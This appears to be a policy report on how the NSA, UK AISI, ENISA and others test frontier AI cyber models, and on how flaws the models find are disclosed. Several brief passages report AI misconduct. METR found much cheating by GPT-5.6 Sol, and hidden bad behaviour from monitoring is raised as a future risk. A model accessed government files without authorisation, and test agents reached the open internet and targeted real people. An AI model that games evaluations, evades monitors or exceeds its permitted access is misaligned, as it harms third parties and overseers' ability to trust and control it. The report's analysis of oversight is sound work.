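| AL3, "white-box" | See all the internal workings and retrain the model | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability, or tests that decide whether to release a model |

The information can cover the training data, the developer's own test results and the design of its safeguards. More access helps evaluators avoid missing a dangerous capability or overstating one. At AL3, for example, they could retrain a model that seemed unable to do a task to see whether it had the ability all along. Evaluators with more access could also leak more, although Charnock and colleagues think technical controls and security rules for visiting evaluators can probably manage this risk.

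Evaluators also need time to fix and repeat their tests. Some have had more than 20 working days, but UK AISI and the research organisation Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. To reproduce a result later, researchers would need continued access to the same version of the model, which is difficult if the developer changes it between the government's test and the release.

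METR's model access to GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly AL1. It could question the finished model and a version without safeguards, and read the models' unedited reasoning. This access let METR detect a great deal of cheating, but not rule out future models learning to hide bad behaviour from OpenAI's monitoring, which it says would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

These levels describe what a developer gives to people running their own tests. Checking an NSA result also requires the agency's tasks, scoring code and run records. A researcher with AL3 access but different tasks might get a different score and not know which one was wrong.

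### Could cleared insiders do all the checking?

A defender of the classified process can reply that people with security clearance could read every task and log, run the tests again and calculate the intervals without releasing any of the material. FrontierMath gives this reply some support, because Epoch AI found the errors without making the private problems public.

But insiders had also checked these tests before and missed the faults. Three experts had looked at every task in SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI's second reviewers had seen a random sample of the mathematics problems. Better AI tools partly explain why the later reviews found more, and the NSA could use those tools too. It would still need reviewers who had not built the test and did not have to defend its past results. The order requires the NSA director to consult other officials about a designation, but that consultation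 does not oblige them to check the test for mistakes.

A separate reviewer would need to read only a sample of the tasks. If 42% of a benchmark's tasks were faulty, a random dozen would include at least one faulty task about 699 times in 700. The reviewer would still have to recognise the fault, and Epoch AI's experience in 2024 suggests that this is harder than it sounds. Even so, a handful of cleared specialists could expose a badly broken benchmark with a few days of work, before anyone relied on it.

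Most of the technical checking can therefore stay classified, as long as the checkers are separate from the people who write the test and apply the threshold. The harder problem is that the checkers cannot show their work to anyone without clearance. A developer who disagreed with a designation, or a bank choosing a model, would have to take the government's word for both the result and the check. Cleared reviewers also come from a small group, and nobody would have thought to invite the LessWrong author who audited SWE-bench Pro to join it.

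The NSA could recover some of that outside scrutiny by releasing retired tasks that contain no secret techniques, along with their scoring code. For current tests, an assessor could publish the number of runs, the interval around the score, the rule on cheating and the number of faulty tasks found. Those details would do little to help an attacker, and without them a reader could easily mistake 11.3 hours for a reliable measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol.

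## The objections of other states

A cleared American specialist could, in principle, check the NSA's benchmark, but a foreign government may see neither the results nor the model, because the most capable models come from American companies. Hospitals and banks in that government's country run much of the same software as American ones, so a model that finds flaws in that software threatens them too.

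Politicians and journalists usually describe the problem as a lack of "access", but the word covers four complaints that need different remedies.

States most often complain that they cannot get the model. Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, quotes Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, who said the EU must have Anthropic's Mythos "on equal terms".

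Other states may also lack the results of tests on a model. Officials in the European dispute seldom raised this as a separate complaint, perhaps because they expected to run their own tests once they had the model. There is some evidence that other states want the results. Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary, said in April that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from UK AISI's work on Mythos, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues that most decision-makers lack "the right data, tools or networks" to prepare for a crisis.

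A third complaint is that other states have no say over the tests or the controls that follow from them. In Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*, Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, says partners should be "included in the process" so that countries apply similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed". Australia has a more direct reason to want a say, because its prime minister disclosed in September that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that this happened during testing.

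Finally, some politicians object to needing a foreign government's permission at all. Yon-Courtin said Europe could not claim to be autonomous "if Washington decides which AI models we are allowed to see". Her colleague Sandro Gozi said Europe could not depend on private companies, or on decisions made elsewhere, to understand its own weaknesses.

Solving one of these problems can leave the others in place. If the Netherlands received the NSA's score for a new model, it would know how the model performed but could not test the model on the software that runs Dutch flood barriers. If it then gained access to the model, it could run that test, but only until the developer or the US government withdrew access.

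### How the EU got access to Mythos

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it claimed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to 12 partners, mainly American companies, and to about 40 organisations that it did not name.

Politico then asked eight national cyber security agencies in Europe what they knew. Only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The BSI had learned something from the talks about how the model worked, but it could not test the model and so could not verify the company's claims. Its head, Claudia Plattner, said the possible arrival of such tools on the open market had profound implications for European security and sovereignty.

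The agencies did have UK AISI's public evaluation, published on 13 April, which gave them independent evidence of what Mythos could do on simulated networks. But the BSI could not use it to determine which German systems were at risk.

The EU had uncertain legal authority over Anthropic while Mythos stayed off the European market. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the EU AI Act, told Politico that this was why the EU had been sidelined. In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS found it unclear whether the Act covers a model that is blocked in the EU but used to hack European systems. It thought Anthropic could probably rely on an exemption for testing before a model goes on sale. The Decoder, however, points to EU guidelines under which a company's internal use of a model can count as placing it on the market, for example if a service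 in the EU depends on that use.

In May OpenAI offered the European Commission its cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that after "four to five meetings" with Anthropic he still could not speculate about access to Mythos. Schaefer reports that the Commission had been trying to get the model for weeks. But Regnier avoided a journalist's question about whether the Commission had requested it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Also in May, thirty members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to the Commission to demand access for ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency.

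Anthropic may not have been free to decide alone who could access Mythos. Schaefer wrote on 12 May that Washington had so far opposed wider access because of security concerns. Later that month, Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to ask for the model, and Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that any final decision would probably require approval. Schaefer does not mention a legal ban, so Washington's opposition at this stage may have been political pressure.

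On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Project Glasswing. American export controls then cut foreign users off from Anthropic's newest models for part of June. On 1 July, Regnier was still talking about "intensifying" discussions to obtain Mythos, so ENISA still did not have the access Anthropic had promised.

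The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, alongside OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that ENISA had Astra within about a week of its release, but got a Mythos model five months after Anthropic first announced one and more than three months after the company had agreed in principle.

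It is doubtful that the tests show the AI Act working as intended, though The Next Web treats them as one of the first clear examples. Anthropic had agreed to admit ENISA to its voluntary programme two months before 2 August, when the Act's duties for the riskiest general-purpose models became enforceable. The Commission said in August that it would seek access to models if necessary, but it has not explained whether this made a difference. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* also notes that Articles 91 and 92 of the Act give the power to evaluate models to the Commission's AI Office, and ENISA is a separate agency.

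In September, ENISA did not have access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released nine days before the Commission's announcement. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission disclosed which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA was testing. It may have included safeguards that developers often remove for UK AISI. It was also unclear what would happen if ENISA found a serious problem.

### The export controls of June 2026

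The Commerce Department's order of 12 June barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and confirmed a fear that many allies already had. Anthropic had launched Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for general use, three days earlier. Mythos 5 was for approved users. The department justified the order as protecting "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to US national security.

The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees. US export rules can treat showing a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so an order of this kind can apply in a company's California offices. The ban also covered cyber defenders from partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A British or German official therefore had no more right to access the models than any other foreigner.

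Anthropic ended up switching the models off for Americans too, so the episode is weaker evidence of how allies would feel about a ban that cut them off while American competitors kept access. It is strong evidence that an agreement with a developer does not guarantee access. Anthropic had begun to widen access to Mythos on 2 June, and ten days later the US government overrode the company's plans for the newer models.

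European leaders met Donald Trump and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the G7 summit in France while the ban was in force. RUSI reports that they did not discuss the directive and that the meeting produced nothing conclusive.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic could release Fable 5 widely, but Mythos 5 returned only to a limited group of approved American organisations, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. UK AISI was nevertheless testing Mythos 5 by late July, and ENISA by 10 September. Axios reported that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again when it saw fit.

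The restrictions also affected OpenAI. Because of government concerns, it had to release GPT-5.6 in stages in June, beginning with a small group of approved American firms. An ally that switched from one American developer to another would therefore still have depended on Washington.

### Britain's head start and its limits

Britain was in a much better position than its neighbours for most of 2026. UK AISI tested Mythos Preview while the BSI was still asking questions about it. In April, Anthropic also planned to bring British banks into Glasswing within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026).

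That advantage looked less secure on 1 September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites a Financial Times report that UK AISI had not received the model before launch, though comparable American organisations had. The Next Web could not verify the report, but UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, later confirmed the main point in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He wrote that, according to Anthropic, "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model" at its release.

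The letter also suggests that Anthropic did not single Britain out. The Financial Times called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from UK AISI before launch, but that is harder to confirm. In April The Decoder counted at least 16 models that the institute had tested, including three frontier models before their public launch. Other important models may therefore have launched without UK AISI testing them first, depending on what counts as "major".

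| Model | UK AISI | ENISA |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, announced 7 April | Published results on 13 April | No access in April or May |
| Mythos 5, launched in June | Testing by late July | Testing by 10 September |
| Mythos 5.1, launched 1 September | No access before release | No access as of 10 September |
| GPT-6 Astra, launched 3 September | Tested before release | Testing by 10 September |

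Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, a senior American official told Politico that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

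The official's claim could be true even though UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release, because the Americans may have finished their tests first. If so, the effect on Britain depends on how long the American review takes. A delay of a few days would be a nuisance, but one that lasted until launch would prevent UK AISI from finding weaknesses in the safeguards in time for the developer to fix them before release. eWeek makes the same point about Mythos 5.1.

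Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, thought the missing model was "just the start of what is to come". He called any British AI strategy that relies on UK AISI for more than the next two years "unserious". Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wanted governments to require independent testing. A British law could cover models on sale in Britain, but Mythos 5.1 was not available to anyone there. The law might therefore not have applied to the model Britain most wanted to examine, the same difficulty the EU had faced in April.

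The dispute seems to have eased in October. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, relayed press reports that the White House had changed its mind. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, then announced that UK AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list them all, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. UK AISI later tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards disabled, so OpenAI, at least, was still supplying models.

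Narayan was confident that access would continue but did not claim it was permanent. He said a country that relies on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The admission is notable because Britain has the best access of any ally and the immediate quarrel was already over.

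Britain also wants to help countries with less access. In April Kendall offered to work on AI security with other "middle powers", such as France, Germany and Canada, and promised that in July she would publish best practice on evaluating models. She insisted that this would not weaken Britain's relationship with the United States. In September the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "single set of global principles and standards", and Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

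These two roles could conflict. UK AISI is useful to France partly because it sees American models early, but a developer or the White House might give it less access if they expected it to share its private findings with France. Test methods are easier to share, since UK AISI can explain how it builds a simulated network without disclosing what an unreleased model did in it.

### NATO and the middle powers

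The disagreement also reached NATO, whose members met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after the export controls ended. Before the meeting, Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, said that AI was changing the threats NATO faced and that the alliance had to adapt. But an official expected the closing statement to mention AI and cyber security only briefly, according to The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit*. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who formerly led NATO's cyber policy, said allies avoid formally discussing subjects on which they disagree, and predicted they would talk informally instead.

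American officials were sending mixed messages. A State Department spokesperson said every ally must adopt "trusted leading-edge AI capabilities", although the United States had just shown that it could withdraw some of them. Senator Jeanne Shaheen planned to attend partly to reassure allies that the United States would not "alienate them" over access to models. NATO members also wanted different things. Britain had a testing institute and wanted to keep its priority for access, while many other members had no access at all.

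Outside Europe, the discussion has been more about dependence than about test data. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the American think tank Brookings, cites the June controls to argue that Japan, South Korea and Europe could remain formally sovereign yet lose practical control over systems they rely on. It recommends that they pool some resources, including testing, while continuing to buy American technology. It describes Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots and industry with investment from 44 companies and organisations, as a promising start. But Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which would leave it exposed to American export controls at another point in the supply chain.

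Joint testing by middle powers might annoy Washington. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter warning recipients that they cannot combine membership of Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains, with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target seems to be the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 founding members. Brookings worries that the wording could also cover projects unrelated to China, which might include an independent testing scheme. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

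RUSI expects restrictions on American models to push more countries towards open-weight ones. It notes that Singapore's national AI programme builds on the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models, and lists regional projects such as Latam-GPT in Latin America and Sarvam in South Asia. A government that downloads an open-weight model can test it without permission, and no other government can disable its copy. The government would still need access to Mythos, or a good account of it, to know what the most dangerous closed models can do.

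Brookings and RUSI describe what they think these countries' interests are. Their arguments should not be treated as the official positions of Japan, India or China, which may want something quite different from American testers.

### Reasons to keep the list short

Developers and the US government have reasonable grounds for caution, because each new recipient adds a place from which someone could leak or steal the data. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Schaefer that Anthropic might want only the best outside testers while "minimizing leak risk and bureaucratic drag". Law called the EU's AI Office "an unknown quantity" and contrasted it with UK AISI's record.

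UK AISI did have more experience than the AI Office in the spring. It had more than 100 technical staff and could pay above standard government rates. The AI Office had more than 125 staff in total, but according to The Decoder it had struggled to hire, with rigid pay scales and a process that took months. The Next Web puts the team that began enforcing the AI Act in August at 36 people. According to RUSI, developers also hesitate because the AI Office is a regulator and might use what it learns against them.

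The Commission also did little to reassure them in public. In May a journalist asked Regnier how the Commission would protect a powerful cyber model if the AI Office, ENISA or another department received it. He said only that the Commission would take the necessary precautions where needed. The Commission had not yet decided then which of its bodies would get OpenAI's model. Publishing detailed security plans can help an attacker, but the Commission could have named the recipient and said whether outsiders would check its security.

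How much risk another tester adds depends partly on how many organisations already have the model. If each of $n$ recipients independently has a probability $p$ of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $p$ is 1%. If one body has the model, adding a second raises the chance from 1% to about 2%. If 150 organisations have it, adding one EU tester raises the chance only from 77.9% to 78.1%, while adding 27 national agencies would raise it to 83.1%. Anthropic planned in June to extend Glasswing to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, so it is hard to argue that a single EU tester would have been decisive, though a separate arrangement with each member state is harder to defend.

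In practice, some recipients pose more risk than others, because some test through the developer's servers while others may hold a copy of the model without safeguards. Even experienced testers can create risks without leaking anything. In July, agents that UK AISI was testing with internet access directed potentially harmful activity at real people and organisations, and AISI declared a security incident. It contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it, and investigators found no real-world harm, according to eWeek.

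Developers have had similar failures. On 9 September, the day before the Commission announced ENISA's access, Anthropic published a review of four incidents in which its models had reached the open internet during supposedly closed tests. These incidents justify strict conditions for every tester, including American ones, but not the exclusion of Europeans in particular.

A rule that admits only testers with a track record is also hard for newcomers to satisfy, because they need models to test before they can build that record. OpenAI was willing to give ENISA its new flagship model within about a week of release, so at least one leading developer thought the risk was manageable.

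According to Mint, the White House's stated reason for going first is to secure American systems before partners receive the models. That could justify a short delay if American agencies were fixing flaws that the models had found. But allied networks may have the same flaws, and their defenders go without a warning for as long as the American review lasts.

### What shared results would solve

If the United States shared the results of its tests but no models, it would meet some of these complaints much better than others.

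| Complaint | What shared results would change | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the model | Other states would know roughly how dangerous it is | They could not use it on their own systems |
| No access to the results | Most of the complaint, if the test conditions came too | They would have to trust the tester |
| No say over the tests | They could spot what the tests left out | Someone else would still choose the tests and the threshold |
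| Dependence on permission | They would keep whatever they had already received | Washington could stop sending results |

The complaint about the model concerns two kinds of access. RUSI separates access for governments that want to assess a model from access for defenders who want to use it to find flaws. Sharing test results could satisfy much of the first group, since a minister in Berlin can learn from a good report whether to worry. The results would do little for a European bank that wants to use Mythos to search its own ageing software, because nobody in the United States has tested that software.

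Even governments would not always gain much from another score. In April the BSI could already read UK AISI's account of Mythos Preview, so a similar American report would have added little. A private list of flaws in software that German institutions use would have helped the BSI far more. Scores would be more useful for a model such as Mythos 5.1, which no foreign institute had tested before release, or for a designation under the classified process, where other states do not know the threshold.

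Sharing results would do little to address other states' complaint that they have no say. They could see from the test descriptions that, for example, nobody had tested a model on European railway signalling. They would then have to either persuade the Americans to add that test or obtain the model and run the test themselves. Sharaf's request that partners be part of the process goes further, since it would require Washington to consult them before deciding on controls.

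An ally would depend less on the United States for a report than for a model in one respect, because it would keep the information it had already received. The Commerce Department could cut off Mythos 5 in an afternoon. But reports go out of date quickly. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, less than three months later. A country that wanted to stay informed would need a steady supply of results, and it would depend on Washington for each new one.

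## Can an agency that also conducts cyber operations hold the data?

The NSA both defends American systems and breaks into foreign ones, so allies waiting for test results from Washington depend on an agency that has its own uses for them. Suppose a model under test discovers a flaw in a firewall that both American hospitals and a foreign defence ministry use. If the NSA tells the manufacturer, the hospitals and the ministry both get a patch. If it stays silent, it keeps a way into the ministry's network but leaves the hospitals exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw.

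Evaluation scores create a milder conflict of interest. An agency that learns which model is best at staying hidden from defenders also learns which one to use in its own operations, and may prefer to keep the scores from its targets. Its director also has a reason to designate more models as covered, because the voluntary framework offers the government early access to covered models. There is no public evidence that the NSA has acted on either incentive.

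### Has the NSA used Mythos for espionage?

In June 2026, the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations and that Anthropic had placed about six engineers at the agency to adapt the model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* gives a more cautious account of the same report. It says the NSA first ran Mythos on its own systems, then looked for flaws in Microsoft's, and had begun to explore offensive uses, but that it is unclear whether the agency has used the model in live operations.

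The Next Web wrote in July that the NSA and CISA had been testing Mythos for both cyber defence and digital espionage, and the New York Times had described the NSA evaluating the model against foreign networks. The NSA has therefore probably at least tried Mythos for espionage, but nobody has publicly confirmed a break-in. A source close to Anthropic defended the work by arguing that America's adversaries could build similar tools, according to Mediafax's *Modelul AI care îngrijorează guvernele ajunge în mâinile serviciilor SUA*.

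The NSA got Mythos as a user, through Anthropic's partner programme, before EO 14409. Users can lose access, and DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported such a loss on 24 June. An agency that loses access as a user might still have a copy of the model for testing, and its operators would have an obvious reason to want to use that copy. Only a purpose limit in the agency's agreement with the developer would clearly prohibit them from doing so.

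### How officials decide whether to disclose a flaw

The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide what to do with newly discovered flaws. "Equities" are the interests that different agencies have in a flaw. *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) sets out the current rules, which favour disclosure unless an agency can demonstrate an overriding interest in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

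Ten bodies sit on the Equities Review Board: the CIA, the White House budget office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), and the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury. The NSA takes part through the Defense Department and also runs the board's secretariat. The process has five steps:

1. An agency that learns of a new, unpublished flaw notifies the secretariat and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
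2. The secretariat alerts the other members within one business day. Any member with an interest then has five business days to agree or object.
3. If members disagree, their experts have seven business days to seek a consensus.
4. If the experts fail, the board decides, by majority vote if necessary. An agency that loses can take the dispute to more senior officials.
5. If the board chooses disclosure, the government aims to inform the software's maker within seven business days. If it keeps the flaw, it reconsiders the decision every year.

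The board considers how many people use the product, how easily an attacker could find and exploit the flaw, how much damage would follow and whether users would install a patch. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for spying, police work or military operations. It also considers the effect on American companies and foreign relations if people learned that the government had known about the flaw. It can choose a compromise, such as publishing a way to block attacks without describing the flaw.

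The White House stressed when it released the charter that agencies with protective missions take part in these discussions. Disclosing flaws also deprives spies of tools. FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) quoted a remark that the government had "given up some really exquisite capabilities" through disclosure.

The public can see very little of how the board strikes this balance. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that the board disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year. Ten of these were reconsiderations from earlier years, so the government had presumably withheld them for a time. ODNI did not know how many of the 39 had since been patched. It also did not publish how many flaws agencies submitted, so the public cannot tell whether the board disclosed most of them or only a small share.

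Some flaws never reach the board because the charter exempts sensitive operations and agreements with foreign or private partners, such as non-disclosure agreements. A classified annex contains the details. The agency concerned keeps its own list of these flaws and reports it to the board's chair. The intelligence committees in Congress receive a classified count of the flaws excluded from review, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*.

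### Would a flaw from a model test enter the process?

The charter predates government tests of frontier models, so how it applies to them depends on how officials read it. It covers any new flaw of which the government "obtains knowledge", which would naturally include one that a model finds on an NSA computer. Under an earlier policy, which the U.S. government (2015) released in part, flaws disclosed by private companies were also expected to enter the process.

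The exception for partner agreements could remove such a flaw from the board's review again. Under EO 14409, developers can attach nondisclosure requirements to the access they give. If an agreement treated everything the model produced as confidential, the NSA might list a flaw internally without asking the board, and the maker of the affected software might never hear of it. This could happen without either side intending it, because a developer's lawyers would want broad wording to protect the model and the NSA would have little reason to object. The agreement could avoid the problem by excluding flaws in other companies' software from its confidentiality terms.

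The VEP also does not cover evaluation scores. If a test showed that a model could evade a popular monitoring tool, officials could treat the result as a fact about the model rather than a flaw in the tool, and no board would have to decide whether to warn the tool's users.

### The clearinghouse

The same executive order created a second route for handling flaws. Section 2(d) of the Federal Register text gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. The clearinghouse is meant to stop organisations from searching for the same flaws twice, confirm that reported flaws are real, and coordinate patches.

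The White House launched its AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, on 14 July. Officials said that engineers from government and industry would work together on fixes, but they would not name the companies involved (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). Participation is voluntary, and Gold Eagle cannot order a company to fix anything.

According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, part of the system now checks incoming reports, removes duplicates and passes suitable ones to VINCE, the platform CISA uses to coordinate disclosure with software makers. The CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* stated that CISA would accept reports only through a new version, VINCE-NT, after 17 November.

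Such a filter is useful because AI models find so many flaws. According to TechTarget's *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan*, Mythos uncovered 10,000 significant ones in a month of screening by Anthropic's partners. That is about 256 times the number the VEP disclosed in a year, though the two figures measure different things. A board that debates flaws one by one could not handle 10,000 a month. It would need to send most of them straight to the software makers and debate only the exceptions.

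Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that outside experts thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first, but that the government had oversold it. One security executive told TechTarget that a vast central database would be an inviting target for foreign states.

When Gold Eagle launched, the administration had not explained who would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Mondaq's later legal analysis, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, names the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War as Gold Eagle's managers but still treats confidentiality and liability as unsettled.

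Gold Eagle does not resolve the NSA's conflict of interest. Mondaq's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* points out that Gold Eagle leaves the classified testing process unchanged, and the order does not require the NSA to pass on flaws it finds in those tests. The order also doesn't stop the NSA from exploiting an unpatched flaw that a company has reported. The unpublished August framework may address either point, but companies need to know before deciding whether to report a flaw.

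### EternalBlue

The best-known case of an agency keeping a flaw secret for too long involved the part of Windows that shares files between computers. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the NSA had built a tool called EternalBlue to exploit the flaw and used the tool for more than five years. The agency warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen its tools. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later.

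On 12 May, attackers using EternalBlue released WannaCry, a program that spread by itself, locked people's files and demanded payment. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 National Health Service trusts. In June, NotPetya, which used EternalBlue and other methods, caused damage that American officials put at about $10 billion. The United States later blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya. According to The Washington Times (2017), the losses added to the pressure for openness that led the White House to publish the VEP charter.

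The case shows that even the NSA can lose a dangerous tool, and that the loss then harms people who had no part in the decision to keep it. The NSA was only one cause of the damage, since WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft released the patch. But if Microsoft had known about the flaw years earlier, its customers would have had far longer to update or replace old machines.

The NSA may have been alone for years in knowing about the Windows flaw that EternalBlue exploited, but anyone with access to the same model could find a flaw that a model test uncovered. A 2017 RAND study of more than 200 secret flaws estimated that outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of them each year, which amounts to about 25% within five years. Widely available capable models should raise that rate considerably. Keeping secret a flaw found in a model test therefore gives the NSA a shorter advantage than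 EternalBlue did, with more risk to everyone else. A thief could also take more at once, because a store of run records might contain hundreds of flaws.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

In the second case, the NSA helped write a standard for NIST, which is now CAISI's parent body. Encryption depends on random numbers that an eavesdropper cannot predict. In June 2006, NIST published four recommended methods of generating them, including Dual_EC_DRBG.

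The method uses two fixed points, $P$ and $Q$, on a mathematical curve where points can be added together. The notation $sQ$ means $Q$ added to itself $s$ times, and working backwards from $sQ$ to $s$ is impractical. The generator starts with a secret number $s$. It outputs the horizontal coordinate of $sQ$, written $x(sQ)$, and uses the horizontal coordinate of $sP$ as its next secret:

$$\text{output}=x(sQ),\qquad s_{\text{next}}=x(sP)$$

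Now suppose that whoever chose the two points knows a number $d$ such that $P=dQ$. That person can reconstruct $sQ$ from the output and multiply it by $d$:

$$d(sQ)=s(dQ)=sP$$

This reveals the next secret, and therefore every later output. The standard removes 16 bits from each output, so an eavesdropper has to try up to 65,536 possibilities, which takes a computer very little time.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possible back door in August 2007, but NIST kept the method in its standard. In September 2013, the New York Times reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested the NSA had planted the weakness. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using the method, and it withdrew its recommendation in April 2014. Others could exploit the method too. In 2015, the network company Juniper discovered that intruders had altered its firewall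 software, and researchers found that the intruders had replaced the point $Q$ with one of their own.

NIST asked outside experts to review how it develops encryption standards. In July 2014, they reported that NIST had depended too heavily on the NSA and advised it to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice itself and reject it when necessary. NIST revised its procedures but still consults the NSA, as the law requires.

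The lesson for CAISI is that a civilian body gains little independence by putting its name on tests its own staff cannot assess. The comparison has limits, because a biased benchmark would not let anyone read encrypted messages, though it could mislead officials about which models are dangerous. Shumow and Ferguson also found the weakness within 14 months of publication because anyone could read the standard, whereas the NSA's benchmark is not public.

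### The defence of keeping both jobs together

Officials who attack networks know what a good test should contain, and agencies with offensive missions do disclose serious flaws. In January 2020, the NSA told Microsoft about a Windows flaw that let attackers disguise malicious software as trustworthy, and allowed the company to credit it publicly. GCHQ's NCSC reported a flaw called BlueKeep, which Microsoft patched in May 2019. Malware exploiting BlueKeep could have spread from machine to machine, much as WannaCry did. These cases show that such agencies can put defence first, but outsiders can't tell how often they do, because the flaws they keep for themselves remain secret.

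Britain chose to combine the two missions when it opened the NCSC inside GCHQ in 2016. In 2018, GCHQ published an account of its own equities process, which also defaults to disclosure. NCSC officials have a leading role in the process, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees it. The arrangement gives British defenders access to secret intelligence about attackers. But it only weakly supports letting the NSA hold evaluation data, because Britain gave model testing to UK AISI, not GCHQ.

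The NSA would still see some flaws if the data moved to CAISI, because the Commerce Department takes part in the VEP and any flaw CAISI submitted would pass through the NSA's secretariat. The main advantage of the move is that the people who saw a flaw first would have no operational use for it.

### Counts and audits

The government could answer much of this criticism if ODNI published, for each year, how many flaws from model tests entered the VEP, how many the board disclosed, how many it kept secret, and how many bypassed the VEP under partner agreements. ODNI could also publish the typical delay before software makers learned of a flaw. These totals would not identify any product or target. Someone might occasionally infer an operation from a very small count, but ODNI could combine several years of data to reduce that risk.

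An audit would have to check that the counts were complete. The NSA could give the evaluators separate computers and managers, and log everyone who opened a run record. Operators could still teach evaluators how real attacks work, but evaluators would send new flaws to the VEP or the software maker, not to the operators. An inspector general with clearance could pick flaws at random from the run records and trace what happened to each one. If the NSA had diverted one flaw in ten, a random sample of 30 would include at least one diverted flaw about 96% of the time.

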